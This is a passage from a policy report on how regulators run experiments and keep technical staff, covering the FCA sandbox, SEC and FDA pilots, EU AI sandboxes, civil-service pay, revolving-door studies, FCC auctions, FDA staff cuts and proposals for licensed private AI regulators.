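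The working paper behind the article, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), attributes this to better information for investors and lower regulatory costs. The gains were largest for small and young firms, which investors know least about. After firms entered the sandbox, a larger share of their funding came from first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, probably because they needed a case officer's advice less. Investors may treat admission as a seal of approval, although the FCA discourages applications from firms seeking its endorsement.

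These figures are open to some doubt because the FCA selected firms that it considered innovative and ready, and investors like the same qualities. A firm may also apply when it is about to expand and would have looked for money anyway. The estimate could instead be too low, because Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found benefits that spilled over to others in the industry. If the comparison firms also benefited, the difference between the two groups understates the sandbox's effect.

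Even a perfect estimate would only show that the sandbox helps firms. Capital raised, survival and patents do not measure what the FCA learned or whether it regulates better as a result. A firm that gives up because an old rule does not fit its product counts as a failure in funding data, but its final report could be more useful to the FCA than those of firms that succeeded.

There is little public evidence that results from the FCA's sandbox have changed a rule. The FCA keeps a firm's proposals confidential unless the firm consents or the law requires disclosure. This encourages firms to be frank but makes it hard for outsiders to trace a rule change back to a test.

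Japan's government set up a sandbox in 2018 partly to gather evidence for revising regulations. In 2019 it let companies test electric scooters on university campuses, and later on public roads under a related scheme. In 2022 parliament amended the road traffic law to create a category for slow scooters that people can ride without a licence. The scooter companies had also lobbied for the change, so it is hard to say how much the trials contributed. Still, the government had decided in advance to send the results to the officials responsible for the rule.

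### The short-selling pilot

The SEC has gone further and tested one of its own rules. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. From 1938, a "tick test" on American stock exchanges barred traders from selling short below the last price, or at the last price if the price had just fallen. The SEC wanted to stop short sellers from pushing a falling share price down further.

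For decades nobody knew whether the test worked. *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007), a study by the SEC's economists, recounts that the agency proposed suspending the test temporarily in 1976 to find out. It withdrew the proposal in 1980 after the New York Stock Exchange and others warned that markets might become more volatile. In 1991 a congressional report stated that the test stabilised the market but cited no evidence.

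In July 2004 the SEC ordered an experiment that would exempt about a third of the shares in the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American companies, from the tick test and from a similar "bid test" on the Nasdaq market. The SEC ranked the shares on each market by trading volume and took every third one, starting with the second, although people often describe the selection as random. The exempt and non-exempt groups therefore had a similar mix of heavily and lightly traded shares, and the economists found that the groups hardly differed before the experiment. The pilot began on 2 May 2005, four months late because trading firms needed time to adapt their systems.

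The economists compared 943 exempt shares with 1,890 others, using data from three months before the start to six months after it. Short sales made up a larger share of trading in the exempt group, so the rules had been restricting short sellers. But the number of shares sold short and not yet bought back did not differ between the groups. Exempt shares on the older exchanges performed 0.24 per cent worse than the others on the first day, but about the same over six months. Prices of smaller companies' shares fluctuated more within the day.

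The main fear was "bear raids", in which short sellers drive a price down, buy the shares back and let the price recover. To look for raids, the economists checked whether exempt shares had more large falls relative to large rises, whether they had more sudden drops that quickly reversed, and whether falls in general tended to reverse more than rises. Some exempt shares had more reversals within five minutes, but upward jumps reversed as often as downward ones, which does not fit with raids.

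The SEC made the trading data public, and four groups of outside researchers ran their own studies at the same time. At a roundtable, nine of the 12 outside experts explicitly supported removing the restrictions and the other three gave no direct opinion, according to a speech published by the SEC (2006). The SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2006) used the results to propose abolishing price tests, and the tests ended for all shares in July 2007. The exchanges had stopped the change in 1976 by pointing to what might go wrong, but this time the SEC could show what had happened to more than 900 companies.

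The experiment could not show everything that would happen if the SEC abolished the rule for all shares. *Unshackling Short Sellers*, a study of the repeal, found that short selling then rose markedly even in shares that had been exempt since 2005, two years earlier. The rule's removal from other shares must therefore have mattered. This is probably because many traders sell a whole basket of shares at once, so the exemption was of little use to them while most of the basket was still under the tick test. For the same reason, repeal made the market slightly less liquid (harder to trade in without moving the price), which the pilot had given little reason to expect.

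The SEC's economists had warned of a related problem, that manipulators might behave well while they knew the SEC was watching. *Review of the Policy Debate over Short Sale Regulation* (McCaffrey, 2010) describes how short selling became controversial again during the crisis that began in 2007. Some critics blamed the repeal for the fall in share prices, though the pilot gives little support for this. In February 2010 the SEC brought back a narrower restriction, which applies only after a share has fallen by 10 per cent in a day. This is consistent with the pilot's results, because the economists collected their data in a calm market and could learn little from it about what a rule does in a panic.

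### Five-cent steps and the limits of the SEC's authority

The SEC's next large experiment tested a rule that Congress had asked it to look into in 2012. American shares normally trade in steps of one cent, known as the tick size. Some politicians believed that larger steps would make trading small companies' shares more profitable for dealers, who would then promote the shares and encourage more companies to join the stock market.

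The tick size pilot ran from October 2016 to September 2018. The exchanges randomly divided about 1,200 small companies into three groups of roughly 400 and kept about 1,400 others for comparison. In all three groups, traders had to quote prices in five-cent steps. In the second group, most trades also had to take place in these steps, and the third had a further rule that favoured public exchanges over private trading venues. Researchers could therefore separate the effects of the requirements.

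More shares became available at the best price, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, so small investors paid more to trade. Rui Albuquerque, Shiyun Song and Chen Yao estimated that share prices fell by 1.75 to 3.2 per cent for companies whose gap had been narrow before. The SEC let the pilot expire and did not adopt the larger steps. In 2024 it decided to allow smaller steps of half a cent for some shares. The pilot was worthwhile even though the proposal failed, because without it the SEC might have raised the cost of trading shares in thousands of companies.

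In December 2018 the SEC approved a third experiment, on the fees that exchanges charge. Many exchanges charge one side of a trade and pay a rebate to the other, so brokers may be tempted to send orders to the exchange that pays them the most, even if another would be better for their customers. The SEC planned to lower the maximum fee for one group of about 730 stocks, ban rebates for another group, and leave fees and rebates unchanged for the rest. The exchanges, which stood to lose business, sued the SEC.

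In June 2020 a federal appeals court struck the pilot down before it had started. The judges held that the SEC may adopt rules to deal with problems, but that Congress had not authorised it to impose a costly one-off rule just to find out whether a problem existed. The short-selling pilot had been legally safer because it relaxed one of the SEC's own rules and imposed few costs. In 2024 the SEC used an ordinary rule to cut the maximum fee for nearly all shares, which proved easier than testing the change on only some of them.

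Between 2004 and 2018 the SEC launched three large experiments, using in-house economists, market data and planned comparisons. This looks more like a routine than lucky improvisation, so it seems to be part of a dynamic capability. But the court case shows that an agency can have a good routine for learning and still lack the legal power to use it.

### Precertifying software makers

The FDA had a similar problem with medical software, because it thought its normal review of each product was too slow for software that companies update every few weeks. In July 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot to see whether it could assess the company instead. A company with good methods for building and monitoring software would then face a shorter review of each product. This would have gone further than change control plans, which cover only specified updates to one product.

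The FDA chose nine companies, including Apple and Roche. Its staff assessed how the companies designed, tested and maintained software, and used the results to prepare "mock" applications for a shortened review. They planned to compare decisions from the shortened review with those from the normal procedure. The FDA still used the normal procedure to decide each real application, so the comparison could not expose patients to an inadequately reviewed product.

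The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains why the agency ended the pilot in September 2022 without adopting the scheme:

- There were only nine companies because American law requires White House approval before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more organisations.
- Few products qualified. The FDA had limited the pilot to new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. When it authorises such a device, it sets conditions that also apply to later, equivalent devices. Conditions designed for the pilot would therefore have applied to companies outside it.
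- The FDA could not require the companies to provide any information beyond what the law already demanded. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that staff found hard to compare.

The agency had made mistakes of its own. It had begun its company assessments without fixed criteria to avoid narrowing the pilot too early, and the results were too vague to support decisions. It collected 250 performance measures, from customer complaints to the number of updates a company had to withdraw. Reviewers found brief summaries of a company's assessment the least useful because they raised more questions than they answered.

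The FDA concluded that the scheme was not practical under existing law and would require new powers from Congress. Those powers would not solve every problem, because the agency also found that a company's general quality could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products. The same applies to AI developers, since a good company can still make a bad product.

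RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* quotes an expert who had warned the FDA early on that it lacked the authority for the full scheme. The pilot improved the agency's understanding of how software companies work, but it took five years to confirm a legal limit that lawyers might have established in a few months.

### Sandboxes for AI

The EU AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2026. In August 2025, only Spain had one in operation and 16 countries had not announced any plans, according to figures from the European Parliament's research service in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus later moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Omnibus also allows the AI Office to set up an EU-wide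 sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*).

The new deadline falls four months before the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start to apply. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and tests take six months, as they usually do at the FCA, no company will finish testing before it has to comply. Companies would still have a reason to join, because the Act protects participants from administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith.

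Unlike the FCA's scheme, the Act also provides a way for sandbox results to reach the people who write the rules. National authorities must send the AI Office and the AI Board yearly reports on what they learned, including, where relevant, recommendations for revising the Act. These reports could be valuable, but the authorities do not yet have much to put in them. Uuk reports that member states exchanged experiences of setting up sandboxes at an AI Board meeting in November 2026. A single country may see only a few systems of each kind, so the AI Office would learn more if all the sandboxes recorded results in the same format.

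In Britain, the FCA has moved faster with AI Live Testing, a scheme in which financial firms use AI applications with real customers or in their own operations. The FCA (2025) planned two groups of about five to ten firms each. The first group, of seven firms including NatWest and Monzo, started in October 2025. The second, of eight firms including Barclays and UBS, started in April 2026. The FCA (2026) lists uses such as investment support, payments by AI agents and the detection of money laundering. Advai, a company specialising in AI testing, provides technical help.

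Live testing is effectively a sandbox. Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's advanced analytics unit, presents it as a way to overcome "POC paralysis", in which firms build a proof of concept but never put it into use. The FCA has already decided not to write special rules for AI, so the tests mainly help firms work out how existing rules apply. They also let FCA staff see the technology up close. However, the FCA selects the firms from volunteers, and they are probably more careful than most. Working closely with these firms may also make regulators more sympathetic to them.

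The second group finishes at the end of 2026, and the FCA will publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Some lessons have already reached other firms through the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, which illustrates good and poor practice with examples from live testing and ordinary supervision. This is the best available sign that a British sandbox has influenced what a regulator expects of firms.

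The sign is fairly weak. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) notes that a parliamentary committee had recommended such guidance by the end of the year, so the FCA would probably have published something anyway. The guidance also explains existing rules without changing them. The FCA's only statement about what will follow from the evaluation is that the findings "may also inform" other areas of its work. The SEC was more specific in 2004, when it said its pilot would help it decide whether to abolish the price tests, replace them with a uniform one, or keep them.

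### Running an experiment on an AI rule

An AI oversight body cannot simply copy the SEC, which had nearly 3,000 companies to divide into groups, because only a few companies develop the most capable models. If a regulator gave half of them a new duty, any difference in results might only reflect which companies were in each half. Suspending safeguards for some dangerous models to see what happens would also be reckless.

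The FDA's mock applications suggest a better design. A regulator can put the same model through two procedures and let only the established one count. It could use this to settle how much computing a safety test should require, a choice that greatly affected the results in the AI Security Institute's studies. The experiment could run as follows:

1. **Ask one question about the rule.** For example, would reviewers choose different safeguards after a test with 50 million tokens than after one with 2.5 million? The regulator should choose its main measure before it sees any data, because some differences always appear by chance. In one set of 32 comparisons, the SEC's economists found a single significant difference and rightly ignored it.
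2. **Establish the legal authority.** The British institute could avoid the question by starting with open-weight models. In the EU, a developer might object if the AI Office used its evaluation powers for research rather than enforcement. Lawyers should settle this before anyone designs the tests.
3. **Choose the comparison.** One team could review the cheap test of each model and another the expensive test, without seeing each other's conclusions. The regulator should assign the teams at random for each model, so that a stricter team does not always get the same kind of test. For a duty that affects how developers behave, such as reporting near misses, it could introduce the duty at different companies on different dates, in random order.
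4. **Set an end date.** Six months might be enough, and a result from older models may no longer hold for new ones. The regulator should also state which rule applies afterwards. The SEC planned to run its short-selling pilot for one year but extended it to August 2007, so that exempt shares would not return to the old rule while it was still deciding.
5. **Publish what will follow from each result.** The regulator might promise to propose the larger test as a requirement if the two teams disagree on more than one model in ten, and to keep the smaller one if they disagree on fewer. If it has tested too few models to tell, it could extend the experiment once. It usually cannot promise a final rule, because it must first consult and consider objections, but it can commit to publishing a proposal, or its reasons for not making one, within three months.

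## Hiring and keeping technical staff

An experiment like this needs two teams who can test an AI model and interpret the results. The companies whose models they would test compete for the same people and pay far more. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, which looks for ways around the safeguards of leading models, advertised for researchers at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists a job at Anthropic's London office, working on making models behave as intended, at £260,000 to £370,000. Built In's *Research Engineer, Science of Scaling* lists another Anthropic job at £260,000 to £630,000.

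The low end of the institute's pay scale is for junior researchers, so a fairer comparison is between the top of its scale and the bottom of Anthropic's, which is still almost 80 per cent higher. The institute also pays about £22,000 a year into the pension of someone at its top level, while Anthropic adds shares in the company.

Public bodies are also slow to hire. AISI applicants can expect up to six stages of tests and interviews, followed by a background check. AISI can sponsor visas for technical staff of almost any nationality, but some roles need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the strictest level. Researchers who have just moved to Britain can therefore join, but usually cannot do work that needs vetting. In the United States, the federal cybersecurity agency was trying to rebuild after losing staff the year before,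 but its chief said roughly 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

AI changes a great deal in the time it takes to hire and train technical staff. A 2012 study found that the FDA took about six months to bring in a new employee (summarised in Pink Sheet's *FDA Workforce Challenges Include Long Hiring Cycle, Large Temporary Staff*), and that scientific and technical recruits then needed one to three years to get up to speed (cited in GAO's *FDA Workforce*, 2022). The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, the tasks would be more than twice as long after six months of recruitment and about 14 times as long after another year of training.

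An AI oversight body has to keep renewing what its staff know, even if nobody leaves, because some technical knowledge goes out of date quickly. Knowing how to design a fair test or spot a misleading statistic will still be useful in ten years, but knowing how to trick a particular model into ignoring its safeguards may be useful only until the next release.

### Pay outside the civil service scales

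The UK's AI Security Institute pays technical staff a civil service salary plus a technical allowance. At the top level the salary is £74,605 and the allowance £70,395, so the allowance nearly doubles a researcher's pay without a promotion. Even the government's special pay framework for digital specialists does not cover these jobs. The institute has recruited research leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has not published how many candidates turn it down over money or how long its researchers stay, so it is hard to say how much the allowance, rather than the work itself, attracts and keeps them.

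American financial regulators have used special pay for longer. In 1989, after hundreds of savings banks failed, Congress exempted the federal bank regulators from the general government pay scale and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. The SEC stayed on the general scale, and more than 1,000 people, about a third of its staff, left between 1998 and 2000. Congress gave it similar freedom over pay in 2002. Departures fell, but the stock market had crashed and private firms were hiring fewer people, so higher pay was not the only cause.

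The power to pay more is of little use until an agency has a procedure for using it. Higher pay did not solve the SEC's hiring problem, for example. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress funded hundreds of new posts at the agency, but it could not fill them quickly under the normal procedure. In 2003 Congress passed another law that let it hire accountants, economists and examiners without a formal competition. The Department of Homeland Security fared worse. In 2014 Congress gave it special powers to hire and pay cybersecurity experts, but the department did not open the new system until November 2021.

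The U.S. House of Representatives' bill on the American AI centre, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 scientists and engineers outside the normal rules and pay them up to the Vice President's official salary, roughly $290,000. That whole section of the bill would expire after five years.

Fifteen experts at the maximum salary would cost about $4.4 million a year, a little over a fifth of the $20 million that the bill authorises, so the centre would reach the cap long before it ran out of money. Running evaluations takes whole teams, and the British institute has more than 100 technical staff. The cap might make more sense for an agency that needed only a few star advisers. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told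 Congress in July that testers are particularly hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector. Cybersecurity Dive describes a broader House bill that would give the centre $300 million over three years and let it pay experts more than the usual government limits.

### Hiring without a formal competition

The FDA offers the best evidence on direct hiring. In 2007 an internal group found that turnover in its key scientific areas was twice that of other government agencies. Janet Woodcock, who led its drug centre, said in Citeline's *Show Me The Money* that it was hard to persuade people to take "a couple hundred thousand dollar pay cut", even for fascinating work. The centre had 600 open posts at the time.

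A federal agency normally advertises a job, screens applicants against minimum standards, gives preference to groups such as veterans, and ranks the rest. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 let the FDA directly appoint qualified scientific and technical staff for medical products, and pay them more. GAO found that the FDA used these powers for the occupations with the largest pay gaps, including physicians.

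Eastern Research Group, a consultancy, studied the results for the FDA from October 2023 to January 2025. According to the slides from FDA's *Public Meeting on the PDUFA VII/BsUFA III Hiring and Retention Assessment* (2025), the drug and biologics centres kept their staff somewhat better than similar agencies and much better than industry. Candidates and managers liked the new hiring power. But the FDA lost good candidates because hiring took too long and nobody told them where their application stood. The agency could not work out how long hiring took because it kept the dates in separate computer systems.

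The comparison with industry is encouraging, though it does not isolate the effect of the Cures Act. Staff named the agency's public-health mission as a major reason to stay, and also valued remote work and flexible hours. But GAO found that the special powers created differences in pay between the FDA's centres, and that employees suspected some centres of poaching staff from others (quoted in Government Executive, 2022).

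Faster hiring helps less when people leave because of the job itself. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) found that vacancies among the FDA's drug investigators, who inspect factories, rose from 9 per cent in November 2021 to 16 per cent in June 2024. The FDA carried out 36 per cent fewer inspections in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019, partly because it had too few investigators. Their reasons for leaving included pay, training, workload and travel, which can take up 75 per cent of an investigator's time. The FDA had started to deal with pay and training, but it had no full plan for travel or workload, because easing them might mean fewer inspections. GAO's recommendation to write such a plan was still open in March 2026.

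A regulator also has to know which skills it will need next. Each of the FDA's medical centres plans for this every year, but GAO found no current plan for the agency as a whole. The last agency-wide plan covered 2010 to 2012, and the officials GAO interviewed had not known it existed. In the theory's terms, the centres had a routine for filling their existing posts, but the agency had none for deciding when to move posts from one kind of expertise to another.

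### Fixed terms, secondments and research time

Kratsios wants the American centre to attract talented people for "tours of duty". The model is DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, whose programme managers usually stay for three to five years. Turnover brings in people who know the latest methods, and a researcher may accept lower pay for a few years but not for a whole career. But DARPA funds research rather than supervising an industry, and a regulator has to remember what it told a company three years ago and treat the next company the same way. If recruits need one to three years to learn the job, a two-year term could end just as they become fully useful. Short terms therefore suit people who build tests better than those who decide cases.

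A secondment lets an agency borrow someone who keeps a job elsewhere. Since 1970, American agencies have been able to borrow staff for up to four years from universities and non-profit organisations, but not from ordinary companies. The National Science Foundation uses many such "rotators". Its inspector general calculated in 2013 that each cost about $36,000 a year more than a permanent employee, because the agency had to match university salaries. Britain's institute also takes people on secondment, and the House bill would let the American centre exchange staff with similar institutes in friendly countries. Such exchanges avoid the danger of borrowing an engineer who expects to return to a developer whose model is under review.

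Regulators can also offer researchers time for their own work and the right to publish it. In 2004, the economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists will accept lower pay for this. He compared the offers received by each of a group of biologists with several job offers, and found that employers that let scientists publish offered the same person less money. Comparing offers to different people would hide this trade-off, because the best scientists tend to get offers that are better in every way.

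The British institute seems to recruit partly on this basis. Its advert offers access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, five days a year for learning, and opportunities to publish. Research also keeps knowledge current in a way no training course could, since a person who spends part of each week attacking new models will notice when an old method stops working. The American centre has less to offer staff who want to publish, since it stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. The House bill would let the centre's director decide whether to publish evaluations, and would forbid releasing information from developers without their consent.

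### Whether future jobs make officials lenient

Many people who join a regulator for a few years will later work for a company it regulates. Critics of this "revolving door" fear capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. An official who hopes for a job at a bank may go easy on banks to please them. But an ambitious official may instead be tough to show skill, because banks and law firms want people who understand the rules and can win difficult cases. Economists have tested both ideas, mostly on financial regulators.

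David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used online CVs to trace the careers of about 35,000 current and former American bank regulators. More officials moved to the private sector when enforcement in their state was intense, and even more people joined the regulatory agencies. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer officials should have moved to banks when enforcement was strict, so the economists concluded that banks were hiring officials for their knowledge of the rules. They also found that people were staying at the agencies for shorter periods than before, especially the most educated, even though the federal bank agencies could already pay above the general federal scale.

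This evidence concerns flows of workers, so it cannot show how any one official treated a future employer. A bank under investigation might hire a former regulator for knowledge, influence, or both. Hiring for knowledge also carries a risk, because officials who profit from understanding complicated rules have a reason to make the rules complicated.

Ed deHaan and co-authors (2015) came closer to measuring individual decisions by following 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They judged how aggressively the lawyers pursued each case by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had pursued their cases more aggressively. The researchers found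 some signs of leniency, mainly among lawyers based in Washington. The data also covered only cases that the SEC decided to bring, so they would not show whether a lawyer did a future employer a favour by quietly dropping an investigation.

Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) studied American financial firms that had hired people from their own regulators, and found that measures of the firms' risk fell in the quarter after the hire. This fits the idea that firms hire former regulators for their expertise, since a firm that hired them for protection from the regulator would be freer to take risks. But the hires may not have caused the fall, because a firm that had already decided to become more careful might hire a former regulator as part of that decision.

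Patent examiners give more cause for concern. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American examiners granted more patents to companies that later hired them, and were also somewhat lenient towards other companies where they might have hoped to work. Judging by later citations, the extra patents were of lower quality. The difference may be that examiners make many small decisions, mostly alone, and few people check whether a particular patent deserved approval, while an SEC lawyer in court works in public against an opponent who may later be hiring.

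A published evaluation that uncovers a serious flaw will impress any employer, including the developer. But staff at an AI oversight body also make less visible judgements, such as whether to count a refusal as a failure or whether a worrying result deserves another week of tests. A developer would notice who tends to decide these in its favour, which may tempt evaluators who hope to work there. The temptation is harder to resist when there are few other places to work, and an expert on frontier models may have about half a dozen possible employers, while a bank examiner has thousands.

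American law already restricts officials' moves from government to industry. Former officials may never represent a company before the government in a specific matter they handled personally. Senior officials must wait a year before contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf, and senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Officials negotiating for a job with a company must recuse themselves from decisions that affect it.

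These restrictions have drawbacks. The one-year limit on contacts applies to officials above a certain salary, and Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that an unusual number of federal employees earned just below it. They conclude that regulators held down their own pay to avoid the limit. A year away from frontier AI would set an engineer back more than a year away from banking would set back an examiner, because so much of the engineer's knowledge would go out of date. A long ban for everyone would probably drive away the people that the special pay is meant to attract.

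The studies therefore support narrow rules over a general ban. An evaluator should have to report the first serious contact with a company about a job and hand over any work on that company the same day. A small agency might then have nobody else who knows the model, so it needs at least two people who can run each important test. A second reviewer should check decisions that favour a developer and attract little attention, because the patent study found a problem with decisions of this kind. Longer waiting periods make most sense for the few officials who decide on fines or withdrawals, and the agency could pay their salaries while they wait. People hired from developers need rules too, because someone who still owns shares in a company has a more direct interest in its success than someone who may apply there one day.

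### How the FCC built its auctions

An agency can sometimes do a lot with a few experts if they know whom to ask. The FCC decides which companies may use which radio frequencies. For a long time it awarded licences after hearings in which applicants argued over who deserved them. In the 1980s it switched to lotteries, which attracted hundreds of thousands of applications, many from speculators with no plans to build a network. Evan Kwerel, an economist on its staff, recommended auctions in a 1985 paper with Alex Felker. Congress allowed auctions in August 1993 and wanted licences issued within months.

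Nobody had run an auction quite like this. A licence for Chicago is worth more to a company that also holds the one for Detroit, so a bidder needs to know what the other licences will cost before committing to one. A simple design could go badly wrong. In New Zealand's 1990 auctions, the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid, and one company that had bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6.

Telephone companies hired academic economists to argue for auction designs that suited them. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, advising Pacific Bell, proposed selling all the licences at the same time over many rounds. After each round, bidders would see the highest offers and could switch to other licences, and no licence would be awarded until bidding had stopped on all of them. Companies would have to keep bidding to stay in the auction, so they could not hide their interest until the end. Preston McAfee, advising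 another company, made a similar proposal.

The FCC hired its own academic adviser, John McMillan, to help Kwerel judge these proposals, and researchers at the California Institute of Technology tested the rules and software in experiments. The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten licences for $617 million. A larger auction, which ended in March 1995, raised more than $7 billion. Milgrom and Wilson won the 2020 Nobel Prize in economics, partly for this work. The companies had paid for much of the best thinking, but the FCC could use it safely because someone on its staff understood the arguments and did not work for a bidder.

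The expertise did not cover everything. In 1996 the FCC let small companies pay for their licences in instalments. Several of the largest winners went bankrupt, and some of the frequencies sat unused for years while the courts decided who owned them. But the auctions became routine. The FCC has held about a hundred, and the law lets it use part of the proceeds to run them.

The rest of the FCC's technical staff had no such protection, and one successful team did not keep the whole agency expert. According to a 2009 report by Congress's auditors, the FCC went from 310 engineers in 2003 to 280 in 2008, and from 63 economists to 54. The iPhone went on sale in June 2007, and demand for mobile data was about to grow enormously. In 2015 the agency decided to close 11 of its 24 field offices, whose engineers tracked down radio interference. These figures do not prove that the FCC's decisions became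 worse, since better equipment can replace some fieldwork.

### The FDA job cuts of 2025

The FDA shows how quickly an agency can lose expertise. Its staff grew from the equivalent of 9,818 full-time employees in 2008 to 19,744 in 2024, according to GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities*. In January 2025 the new administration froze hiring across the government, and in March the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA posts. Others took early retirement or resigned. MedTech Dive reports that the agency lost more than 4,400 people, about 21 per cent of its workforce, between September 2024 and January 2026.

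FDA's *Net Hiring Data* allow a closer look at its drug centre, which reviews new medicines:

| Period | Joined | Left | Staff at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to September 2024 | 546 | 287 | 6,044 |
| October to December 2024 | 102 | 88 | 6,058 |
| January to March 2025 | 13 | 134 | 5,937 |
| April to June 2025 | 5 | 251 | 5,691 |
| July to September 2025 | 6 | 746 | 4,951 |
| October to December 2025 | 46 | 109 | 4,888 |

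More people left in the summer of 2025 than in the two fiscal years before the cuts combined. The hiring freeze also limited replacements, with only 24 people joining the drug centre in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 412 in the same months of 2024. Over 15 months, the drug centre shrank from 6,044 people to 4,888, and the biologics centre, which covers vaccines and gene therapies, shrank from 1,373 to 1,122.

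The agency also cut hiring staff who could have helped it recover. FDA officials told the September 2025 meeting that the central hiring office had lost about 30 per cent of its staff, and that the drug and biologics centres' own management offices no longer existed. The consultants had just reported that the FDA's improved hiring system worked well, but their data ended in January 2025. The officials argued that a single central service would work better in the long run and had already removed two to four steps from the approval process. They had also won exemptions from the freeze for more than 1,050 posts.

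The recovery has been slow. In 2026 the FDA was still working through hundreds of selections for those posts, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November. Its commissioner had resigned, and the Senate had not yet confirmed a successor.

The effect of the cuts on the agency's work is harder to measure. Eight leaders of companies and institutions with drugs in trials told BioCentury (*FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight*, 2025) that contact with the agency had become slower and its advice on early and middle stages of development had worsened, with small companies suffering most. Lawyers who deal with the FDA's device centre told MedTech Dive that its feedback had become inconsistent. Most of BioCentury's sources wanted to remain anonymous,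 and companies have always complained about the FDA, so these accounts are weaker evidence than the staff figures. But they agree with one another and describe what one would expect when experienced managers leave, because advising on an unusual trial takes more judgement than a routine check of a finished application.

Some effects of the cuts will appear only later. GAO says that a new food or drug inspector may need two to three years of training. The drug centre grew by 259 people in the year before the cuts. At that rate, it would need about four and a half years to return to its former size.

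An AI oversight body could lose a similar share of its expertise without any political decision. The drug centre lost about a fifth of its staff in fiscal year 2025, and eight resignations would take the same share from the EU's safety unit, which has about 40 people. Even one departure can matter. Jade Leung, who helped establish the British institute, left her full-time post as its chief technology officer in September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office, though she still advises it as vice-chair. In October the American administration planned to move three senior officials from its AI centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

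## Using outside auditors and certifiers

If a regulator can lose a fifth of its specialists when eight people resign, a government agency may be a poor place to keep a country's AI expertise. Some scholars therefore want private organisations to do most of the technical work, because they could pay market salaries and change their methods without waiting for a new law. The government would decide which organisations may check AI developers and step in when those organisations fail.

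### Private regulators with a licence

The best-known proposal comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who outlined it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their starting point is that Western AI rules lack technical detail. Canadian toy regulations specify how fast a flame may travel across a doll's fabric, but no rule specifies as precisely how "robust" or "explainable" an AI system must be.

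Governments expect private standards bodies to fill this gap. Hadfield and Clark object that these bodies have mostly produced procedural requirements, such as having a policy on fairness, and that most of the engineers who write the standards work for companies that will use them. Some of the open questions are also political. People who answer to the public should decide how to measure discrimination by an AI system, for example.

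In a "regulatory market", the government would set the goals and private regulators would work out how to reach them. Suppose the goal is to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons:

1. The government sets an outcome. It might require high confidence that even expert attackers cannot get a model to help non-state groups make certain toxins.
2. A government expert group licenses several private testing companies whose methods it considers good enough.
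3. Every developer of frontier models must hire one of these companies, which decides how to test the model and what the developer has to fix. The government can also let it impose fines.
4. The expert group keeps checking the testing companies' work, and can suspend or revoke the licence of one that performs badly.

Developers pay the private regulators and can switch between them. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to cut costs and attract investment in better testing tools. They do not expect it to lower safety, because every licensed regulator has to reach the same outcome. But this depends on how well the government can measure the outcome. It can count crashes by self-driving cars, but nobody can count the attacks a safeguard has prevented, so the expert group would have to judge the tests instead. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need the expertise to do this. Governments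 would also need enough licensed regulators to be able to shut one down.

China's experience is some evidence that governments can supply technical detail. Its state standards body turned a 2023 regulation on generative AI into numerical tests by early 2024. A developer must write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that these requirements' effect on the quality and cost of Chinese models is unknown. Precise numbers also do not guarantee a good test, because developers write their own questions and can make them easy.

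### Certification in return for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version for the United States. American tort law lets people sue a company whose carelessness has harmed them. Ball worries that judges and juries with no knowledge of AI will set the first safety standards through individual lawsuits.

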